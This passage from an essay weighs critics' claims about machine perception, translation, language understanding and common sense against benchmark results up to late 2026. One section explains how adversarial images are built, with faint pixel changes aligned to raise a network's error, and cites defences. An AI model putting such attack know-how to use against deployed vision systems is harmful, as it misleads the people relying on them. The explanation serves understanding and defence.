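Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a 20-question version. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. These comparisons are rough because there were only 20 questions and all the children attended one school.

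In one failed task, three tangled lines led from a cup, a newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini described each route in words, such as "down the second vertical line", and swapped two of the lines where they crossed. Chen and colleagues think that models lose the exact shape when they convert it into something like language. *KidVis* (2026), which tested models on ten kinds of child-level task, also found a large gap, but with a different sort of error. Models often gave details that were biologically correct but not in the picture. They seem to have answered from what such things usually look like.

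These results describe how particular models work, and there is direct evidence that training can change them. *Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry* (2025) tested models on perception tasks that people find easy, such as reading text hidden in an image. Neither worked examples nor further training of the language network helped, but further training of the vision network brought rapid improvement.

Scores on BabyVision then rose quickly. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 68.5 per cent in June 2026. In July ProPakistani, a news site, published a table with scores of 90.5 for Claude Fable 5, 88.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7 for Kimi K3. Those three could write and run Python programs, for example to enlarge part of a picture or measure it, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 49.7 from January. Using such programs still counts as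 a digital computer doing the task, though a critic could object, as Taube did about chess, that measuring a line is not seeing it. The questions are also public, and companies can train on similar puzzles, which may account for some of the gain.

Tests from late 2026 that look less like children's puzzles give mixed results. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws floor plans of 50 flats, each from about 20 photographs. Random drawing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline tie at 0.586. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), published in November, has 161 questions about scientific images. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64 per cent, and models often answered wrongly even after inspecting an image at length. That test requires scientific training as well as eyesight, so it is weak evidence about skills that small children have.

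The claim that chatbots lack the basic visual skills that people have is a method claim. Chen and colleagues never claimed that computers could not acquire these skills. In July 2026 the claim was *standing so far*, with chatbots less than four points below the adults' 94.1 per cent. But their score had risen from 49.7 to 90.5 per cent in six months, and stronger models have appeared since, so the claim does not deserve much weight.

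### Images made to fool networks

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network put it in the wrong category. The best-known example came a year later from Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy. A network identified a panda in a picture with 57.7 per cent confidence. After they added a faint pattern that changed each pixel by less than one per cent of its range, the network labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

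Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on a picture, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. Tiny changes are enough because there are so many pixels. For example, a single unit might multiply 150,000 input values by weights of equal size and add up the results. If the attacker moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the total, all the changes add together. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical effect is about 390 times smaller (the square root of 150,000). This is why changes designed by an attacker can alter the network's answer when random noise of the same size does not.

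The usual reply is that people have illusions too, and Papert had already told Dreyfus that some programs made the same mistake as people about the Müller-Lyer lines. A 2018 experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues gives this reply some support. They showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, and the alterations that fooled networks also pushed people towards the wrong answer. An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate the worst possible picture for it, but no one can do this for a particular human brain.

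But the reply is only a partial answer, because people given time to look do not mistake the panda for a gibbon. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found a likely reason in 2019. They altered pictures so that a network misread them, relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary pictures far better than chance. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture, so a network can recognise cats reliably partly by using patterns that people don't notice.

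Engineers can reduce the weakness by training networks on altered pictures. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images with ten categories. They estimated that people would score only about 90 per cent, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The claim that deliberately altered images fool networks more easily than people is therefore *standing so far*, as a method claim. The claim that a network that can be fooled this way was never really seeing is a meaning claim, and *not testable*.

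## Language and translation

Descartes thought conversation would always expose a machine, but the first language task that governments paid researchers to automate was translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus drew on, started on machine translation at MIT in 1951. He thought that in mid-1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full time. He gave these figures in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), a survey in which he argued that the field's main goal was out of reach.

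### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960) argued against the goal of fully automatic high-quality translation in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. He meant translation that needs no human editor and is as good as the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. In his example, a boy named John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader picks the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do so.

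Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. Nothing in the story gives the size of a toy box or a fountain pen, but the reader already knows these sizes. A program would need that knowledge too, and therefore a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.

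Bar-Hillel called this idea "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but said nobody had seriously proposed a way to get it to make them when a person would.

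He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. His argument required only that they occur sometimes, because a publisher who wants reliable quality would then have to pay someone to check.

Bar-Hillel rules out success "in the foreseeable future" in the appendix, but in the survey he says the goal is unattainable "altogether". Two years later, he wrote that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel 1962). The stronger claim is the one to score, because he repeated it.

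### What the ALPAC report ended

In 1964 the three US agencies that had paid for most of the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine it. ALPAC (1966) concluded that nobody had yet produced a useful machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that nobody was about to. In one sample it printed, a program translating a Russian article on space biology listed the seeds used in an experiment as wheat, peas, "onion/bow", pine and beans. The Russian word *luk* means both onion and bow, and the program could not determine which meaning fit a list of seeds. In a test on physics papers, people who read raw machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

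The committee also found that the government had no shortage of translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

The historian of machine translation John Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and gave the public the impression that the technology was hopeless. But in *ALPAC* (1996) he thinks people exaggerate the report's effect. Georgetown University's project, which the committee criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963, and a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. The committee recommended continued work on computer aids for translators, and its chairman urged support for computational linguistics.

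ALPAC saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. This claim about timing was correct. The committee never said that computers could not translate, so people who later cited it as proof of failure overstated its conclusion.

### How translation programs got their encyclopedia

Bar-Hillel discussed both statistics and learning. He thought researchers wasted time on word counts, and he warned against letting a program choose a translation merely because it was the most frequent one. He also wrote that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently translate well. But he did not consider a machine that learns from an enormous quantity of text.

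Around 1990, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM built programs that learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Such a program gives each candidate translation a score made of two probabilities multiplied together:

score of candidate = P(candidate) × P(original | candidate)

The first factor measures how plausible the candidate is as a sentence in its own language. The second measures how likely the original would be if the candidate were its translation. The program estimates both from counts.

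Suppose the program is translating Bar-Hillel's sentence into German, where *Stift* is a writing pen and *Laufstall* is a playpen. Say, using invented numbers, that *Stift* corresponds to "pen" half the time and *Laufstall* only one time in twenty, because English writers usually put "playpen". The second factor then favours the writing pen by ten to one, so the program will choose the playpen only if the German sentence containing *Laufstall* is more than ten times as plausible as the one containing *Stift*. But these programs counted runs of only a few words, and boxes in playpens and boxes in fountain pens are both so rare in print that the counts were little help in comparing the two sentences. Bar-Hillel's doubts about frequencies were sound for programs like this.

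From 2014 researchers trained neural networks on whole sentences instead, and in 2017 a team at Google introduced the *transformer* for translation. A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers. It then updates each list several times by mixing in information from the other words, and weights learned in training determine how much each of those words counts. After the last update, the numbers for "pen" also reflect "box", "toy" and "in", so the network can give a high probability to the German word for a playpen.

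Today's chatbots use the same design and are trained mainly to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. Information about which objects fit inside others improves those predictions, so training tends to build it into the weights without anyone having to write the encyclopedia. Like people, the network doesn't store an endless list of facts about chairs. Weaver's suggestion of looking at the surrounding words works once a program has learned enough from other texts, and chatbots now translate the story about John correctly.

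### Machines against professional translators

Each year the Conference on Machine Translation has people mark errors in translations by many systems and by human translators it commissions. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human translations ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three pairs annotated in 2024. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2025 results for 15 pairs, on texts the organisers chose for their difficulty. The human translation was in the leading group for only six pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than every other system in 14 of the 15.

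Those judges may have worked too fast to notice fine differences. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional translators re-examine English-to-Russian translations from 2024. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds in the original contest, and found about seven times as many errors. The human translation and the best system both scored 83.9 out of 100 for overall quality. The system had fewer or milder errors, but the human version read more naturally.

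Scores on some of these contests are now so high that they separate good systems poorly. According to *North Small Translate* (2026), when the AI company Cohere had people judge the same strong system on the 2024 and 2026 tests, the 2024 test was nearly solved for major languages, while the 2026 test was much harder. Models also do well on some unusual material. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, by Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), specialists gave translations of expository Greek by the ancient physician Galen an average of 95.2 out of 100. But when translating scientific texts from English into Turkish, models still follow expert terminology much less well than human experts do, according to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026).

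People can still write sentences like Bar-Hillel's that machines mistranslate. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 of them, collected from volunteers in 109 languages. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine, so the translator has to infer from the record that these nurses are men and choose another word. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestra*. The best model passed about 42 per cent of a selection of the hardest examples.

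Zouhar and colleagues accepted an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed it, so the figure does not measure ordinary performance. When 22 bilingual people graded a sample without being told what each example was testing, they gave the human translations 81 out of 100 and Gemini 77. The failures also do not look like a fixed limit, because models that received a description of the trap passed about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent without it. They could produce the right translation but had failed to identify what the sentence required.

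Bar-Hillel's claim therefore *failed but was right about the methods of its day*. Machines now match or beat the average professional on ordinary prose in many language pairs, using the world knowledge he said they would need but wrongly thought nobody could supply. His warning that smooth output can hide serious errors has held up better than his prediction, since readers who know no Czech would see nothing wrong with the sentence about the nurses.

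Bar-Hillel made a separate claim about fiction. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he wrote that translating a novel well requires, among other things, knowledge of the author's life and background, imagination and some creative ability. *Time* reported in *Translation Trouble* that he had given up all hope of a machine making an acceptable translation of real literature.

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, tested this with the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Keen readers compared the published English translation with one that a group of AI agents had drafted, reviewed and revised. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 side-by-side comparisons of short passages, and in 19 of 30 cases after reading whole extracts of about 30 pages, though the second result could be due to chance. They correctly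 identified the machine's version in 17 of 30 cases, hardly better than chance. The claim that a machine cannot make an *acceptable* literary translation has probably failed, at least for translation into English, but the claim that it cannot equal a good published translator is *standing so far*.

### Eggplants, promises and an octopus

Good translation leaves open whether the program understands anything, and several later critics took up that question. Terry Winograd, for whom a test of common sense is now named, had written a program that followed typed instructions about toy blocks. By 1986 he had turned against the approach behind it. *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which he wrote with Fernando Flores, tells a story in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told that there is, looks and sees none, and then learns that the answer referred to water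 in the cells of the eggplant.

In an example from Winograd and Flores, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless, because the person asking was thirsty. Winograd and Flores held that no fixed definition of "water" covers every such situation. A programmer has to decide in advance which objects and properties a program can deal with, and the program then has no way to detect anything else. Dreyfus made much the same objection. It was right about programs built from written definitions, but chatbots answer the refrigerator question as a person would, without having been given a definition of water. The claim *failed but was right about the methods of its day*.

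Winograd and Flores also argued that asserting or promising something is a commitment for which the speaker is answerable, and that a computer cannot be answerable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal gave this view some support when it made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the argument is about the standing that people give to a speaker, so better answers from a computer cannot refute it. As a claim about understanding, it is a meaning claim, and *not testable*.

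In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against language models, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They defined *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and *meaning* as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its data contain only one side of the relation.

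Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can call the catapult a great idea. Then a bear attacks, and A, holding some sticks, asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have nothing useful to say. In an appendix they gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were no help.

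Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. A defender of Bender and Koller's argument can fairly object that the octopus overheard only two people, while chatbots learned from vast amounts of text, including a good deal about bears. Companies have also trained them on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers, which Bender and Koller would count as information beyond form. But models trained on text alone had already improved a great deal on GPT-2.

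Other work suggests that text carries more information about the world than the story implies. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the relations among colour words inside text-trained models partly match the relations among colours as people perceive them. In the same year William Merrill and colleagues analysed mathematically a learner that can check whether two expressions are equivalent but never sees what they refer to. It can work out which expressions mean the same if each one has the same meaning everywhere, but if meanings change with context, as they do in English, there are cases no algorithm can handle.

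The octopus argument includes the prediction that a system trained on form will reveal that it doesn't understand when a conversation turns to a new situation in the world. That prediction has failed for written conversation. The conclusion that such a system has no grasp of meaning depends on whether the system can have communicative intentions. Critics can hold that view, as Searle did, however well the system answers, so it is not testable.

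### A machine passes as a person

The octopus was trying to pass for B, much as a machine tries to pass for a person in Turing's game. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the game in its original three-player form. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes and then decided which was the person. The 284 participants, who were students and people recruited online, played 1,023 games.

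| System | Instructions | Judged to be the human, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Adopt a persona | 73 |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B | Adopt a persona | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36 |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | Written rules | 23 |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 21 |

When GPT-4.5 played a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators correctly identified the real human only 27 per cent of the time. Turing had forecast that they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, but he expected this about 25 years earlier.

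The gap between 73 and 36 per cent shows how much the result depended on acting the part, and most interrogators made small talk instead of probing for weaknesses. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a specialist with an hour to spend would be fooled. The interrogators were not just guessing, since they identified ELIZA correctly about three-quarters of the time. The claim that no machine could pass for a person in a short typed conversation has *failed*. Jefferson's demand that the machine should also feel something remains a meaning claim.

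### Languages that people could not learn

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, attacked chatbots in a *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. In one example, they expected a program to misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone, but chatbots correctly read it as meaning that nobody can reason with him.

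Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull's main argument was about learning. Chomsky has long held that people are born with a universal grammar, which restricts the languages a child can acquire. For instance, grammatical rules work on phrases and do not count words. No known language forms the negative by putting "not" after the third word of every sentence, although the rule is simple to state. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese along with invented rules of this kind. The participants learned both, but activity in a brain region important for language increased with practice only for the real rules. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote that language models, by contrast, learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility".

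In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested that claim. They altered English text to make a range of impossible languages and trained a small GPT-2 network from scratch on each. In some languages the words came in random order. In others, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural came exactly four words after the verb. The networks learned ordinary English better than the impossible languages, and the more extreme the change, the worse they did.

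But shuffling words destroys information that any learner needs, so difficulty learning shuffled languages does not show a preference for human grammar. The counting rule is the better test, though the linguist Tim Hunter pointed out a flaw in it. Kallini and colleagues compared a marker four words from the verb with a marker right next to it. To separate the effect of counting from that of distance, they needed a comparison language in which the marker is also some distance from the verb but its position depends on phrases.

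Studies of other languages have since disagreed. In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on a dozen languages and found that it mostly learned them more easily than altered versions, though the two groups overlapped. The same year, Imry Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally well.

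Taken literally, the "equal facility" claim has *failed*, because some impossible languages are harder for networks to learn. The narrower claim, that networks have no built-in bias toward the kinds of rules human languages use, is *standing so far*. All three experiments used a small network from 2019, so they don't show what larger ones would do.

Neither result shows a limit on what machines can do with language. A learner that can acquire both English and a language no person could master is, if anything, more capable than a child. Chomsky argues that we cannot use such a learner to explain why human languages are the way they are, and he may well be right about that.

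His co-authored essay also denied that the programs could explain anything. Gašper Beguš and colleagues later gave several models problems from university linguistics, some in invented languages. OpenAI's o1 correctly diagrammed sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, and did much better than the earlier models. These results are strong evidence against that part of the criticism.

The strongest linguistic objections today concern how models get their ability. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while large models train on trillions. Entrants in the BabyLM contest train networks on a child-sized amount of text, and the best entry in 2023 did about as well on a standard grammar test as networks trained on thousands of times more data. But those small networks cannot hold a conversation as well as a ten-year-old can, so the claim that machines need far more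 language than children do is *standing so far*.

Thomas McCoy and colleagues found another difference when they asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been moved a fixed number of places through the alphabet. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. They traced this gap to GPT-4's training to predict probable text. Later models make fewer such errors, so this too is a claim about method, and a weaker one than it was in 2023.

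### Hofstadter's collapsing beliefs

Douglas Hofstadter, whose forecast about chess failed in 1997, made a similar claim about translation. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, published in *The Atlantic* in January 2018, he tested the program on his own sentences. In one, a couple own everything in pairs, such as his car and her car. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so *sa voiture* can mean either "his car" or "her car". The program wrote, in effect, that there was *sa voiture* and *sa voiture*. A human translator would see the problem and add *à lui* and *à elle*, "his" and "hers".

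Hofstadter concluded that the program processed text without understanding it. He saw no reason in principle why machines could not one day translate novels and jokes superbly, but he thought they would first need to be as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people, which he considered extremely far away. As in 1979, he assumed that a machine would need a whole mind to master one difficult skill.

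Five years later he told an interviewer that it is traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He attributed his change of mind to chess, then Go, then better and better translation, then intelligible answers to difficult questions. He had always accepted that machines might rival human intelligence, but had thought this too remote to worry about. Now he feared that they would soon eclipse people.

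He also identified the assumption that had misled him. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had argued that thought depends on loops, in which a system turns back on itself. In a language model, the signals that produce each word pass through the network in only one direction. He said it made no sense to him that deep thinking could come from such a network, and that this just showed he was naive.

Hofstadter changed his mind more openly than most sceptics, without claiming that he had only meant the programs of 2018 or that translation had never been a good test. His 2018 claim that superb translation was extremely far away has *failed* for ordinary prose, and for novels it is close enough to failing that he was right to abandon it. He kept some of his objections, and complained in *The Atlantic* that same summer that GPT-4 sounded nothing like him when asked to explain in his voice why he had written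 his book.

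## Common sense and unfamiliar problems

Understanding Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen requires a fact so ordinary that nobody would think to tell it to another adult. AI researchers use "common sense" to mean the whole stock of such facts, together with the ability to bring up the right one when it matters. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames a lack of common sense for the failure of the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. The specialists relied on everyday knowledge without noticing it, so it never got into the rules, and the programs broke down in new situations.

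### Trying to write it down

John McCarthy, one of the researchers who bet against Levy over chess, thought the facts could be written as sentences of logic. In 1958 he proposed a program called the advice taker. He said it would have common sense if it could deduce for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knew. In his example, a man at his desk at home has to get to the airport. From a handful of sentences about desks, garages and cars, the program should conclude that he must walk to his car and drive. Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas".

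Eleven years later McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described an obstacle they named the *frame problem*. Suppose a program has recorded that a robot and a cup are in the kitchen, that the cup is blue and that the lamp is on. It also has a rule that when the robot carries something to a room, both end up in that room. The robot carries the cup to the study. The program can now deduce where the robot and the cup are, but not that the cup is still blue or the lamp still on, because those facts were recorded only for the earlier moment. The programmer has to add that carrying a thing doesn't change its colour, that it doesn't affect lamps, and so on. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, that could mean nearly 100,000 statements about what does not change. A general rule that nothing else changes would be false, because any tea in the cup would move too.

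Researchers tried a default rule that facts persist unless something is known to change them. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a flaw in it. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. The rule allows the expected story, in which the victim dies, but it equally allows one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, because each story breaks the default exactly once. Raymond Reiter and others repaired this in the 1990s, for instance by writing one rule for each kind of fact that lists everything that can change it, which cuts 100,000 statements to about 1,000.

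So logicians largely solved the frame problem for small worlds in which somebody has already listed the facts and the actions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others used the name for the wider problem of how a program could tell which of the millions of things it knows are relevant to its task. Dennett imagined a robot that has to pull a wagon out of a room before a bomb goes off. The bomb explodes while the robot is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Logic did not solve this wider problem, which Dreyfus had raised with his examples of the racehorse and the goldenrod.

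The largest attempt to supply the facts was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. His staff entered common knowledge by hand in a logical language. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held some 24 million rules and assertions and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. It could have odd gaps. Cyc once generated a question about whether a man called Fred was still a person while he was shaving, because people have no electrical parts and Fred was holding an electric razor. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually hold enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. It found some commercial uses but never reached that point.

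Dreyfus went further, arguing in his books that common sense is mostly not a set of facts. In his view, people know how to get about in the world because they have bodies, needs and a culture, and something that lacks these cannot acquire that know-how as information. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote, more bluntly, that computers "don't give a damn". This is a stronger version of the claim that common sense needs a body, since it requires a human life and not just sensors.

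Lenat answered by citing Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth, had never used her hands, and had learned about the world mainly from books that others read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body with an inside and an outside, and feelings through which she could understand other people's. The reply is fair, but it narrows his claim considerably. If so little bodily experience is enough for a person, it is hard to say how much a machine would need, or to rule out in advance that it would need none.

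### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he thought only a program with common sense could pass. He took the idea from a pair of sentences by Winograd about councilmen who refuse some demonstrators a permit. The reason is "they feared violence" in one sentence and "they advocated violence" in the other.

A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes whom a pronoun such as "they" refers to. Readers notice the change without effort. The sentences are written so that neither grammar nor how often words appear together reveals the answer. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so any method that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearer noun, is right about half the time.

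*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collects the results. Levesque's collaborators Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern helped write it, as did the psychologist Gary Marcus. The machine scores are for the same 273 sentences, except in the 2016 contest, which used 60 similar questions taken from published writing.

| Year | Who or what | Correct, per cent |
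|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entries in the only contest | 58 |
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | 57.1 |
| 2018 | Small language model | 63.7 |
| 2019, February | GPT-2 | 70.7 |
| 2019, May | Language model trained further on similar questions | 72.5 |
| 2019, November | Larger model trained on about 40,000 similar questions | 90.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no such training | 88.3 |
| | People, on 143 of the schemas | 92.1 |

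Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that he was right. They wrote that the test was easy for people and easy to mark but did not measure common sense. They had assumed that because people use everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, a program must do so too. Hofstadter and Kasparov had earlier made the same mistake about chess.

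Some of the evidence for this account is strong. Another group had found that word associations alone give away the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed such clues and marked more strictly, scores dropped significantly. They also suspected that the sentences had appeared in the models' training text, since the collection was online. Such exposure cannot be the whole explanation, because by June 2019 a program had reached 89 per cent on a set that had never been released, against about 96 for people. Kocijan and colleagues also concede that Elazar's group studied models trained for the task, which leaves GPT-3's score unexplained.

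### Lists of failures

Sceptics also published specific examples that language models got wrong. Marcus had done this with GPT-2, and a post called *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* tested its successor on the same examples, such as how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each. GPT-3 handled them all well.

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, wrote new commonsense problems to test GPT-3. In the best known, you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because you have a cold, and are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by saying that you drink it and "are now dead". Davis and Marcus (2022) report in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that, of the full set of 157 tests, GPT-3 succeeded on 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16.

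They wrote that report because the blogger Scott Alexander had taken six of the prompts and argued that bigger models were outgrowing such mistakes. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) raised a reasonable worry that the company might be patching published failures by hand. It described a question about a meaningless correlation that had at first drawn rambling nonsense and now drew the same sensible sentence every time. A corrected answer to a famous question is poor evidence of general ability. Davis kept finding new failures that summer, though *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* calls its examples "somewhat cherry-picked".

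Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a bolder claim in an interview in January 2022. He believed that no text in the world explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that a model trained on text would therefore never learn it, not even "GPT-5000". Within about a year chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. His inference was wrong because a model can learn this from enough stories about trays, carts and removal vans, even if no text explains it. His prediction *failed* as a method claim about learning from text. His wider view, that text alone will not teach a machine to act in the physical world, is a different claim.

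Models kept failing on questions that resemble a familiar one but differ in a detail that matters. In 2024 Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has three brothers and six sisters. The answer is seven, because Alice is a sister too. Most of the leading models usually got it wrong, and their success rate varied widely when only the numbers changed. The same year, people altered the old riddle in which a surgeon is the boy's mother to say that the surgeon was his father, and chatbots still answered "his mother". Newer models, which work through many steps before answering, solve both. But the best translation systems made the same kind of mistake in 2026 with the sentence about two male nurses. They had the relevant knowledge but didn't recognize that the sentence required it, which is a much milder form of Dennett's version of the frame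 problem.

### Puzzles nobody has seen before

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to design a test on which stored knowledge would not help. In 2019 he argued that intelligence is how efficiently someone acquires new skills, not how skilled they already are, and he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In one, green lines enclose some empty cells, and in the matching grid those cells have turned yellow. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only concepts that Chollet considered basic to human thinking, such as objects, numbers and being inside something.

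Version 2, from March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. Version 3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and comes without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

The human baselines need careful interpretation. In a later study, people solved an average of about 64 per cent of the harder public puzzles in version 1. On version 2 the average was about 60 per cent, though at least two people solved each puzzle. For version 3, the foundation that runs the tests watched about 500 members of the public play. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the version 3 score compares the number of actions a program needs on each level with the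 median among players who finished that level. An average person would therefore not reach the "human score" of 100 per cent, because many players do not finish every level.

| Version | Date | System | Score, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Best contest entry | about 20 |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7 |
| 1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 |
| 2 | November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24.0 |
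| 2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2 |
| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 |
| 3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5 |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 or 99.9 |
| 3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 or 100 |

Most of the later figures come from the ARC Prize foundation's leaderboard; the one for GPT-5.2 Pro comes from IntuitionLabs. The o3 score cost about $20 a puzzle, and o3 reached 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. The 2025 contest winner spent 20 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize, because contest programs must run offline on limited hardware. These programs have also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on version 2 this December, the best scoring 91.25. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on an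 openly available model, that scored 87.22 on version 2 and 75.56 on version 3, and attributes this to many small choices in design and training.

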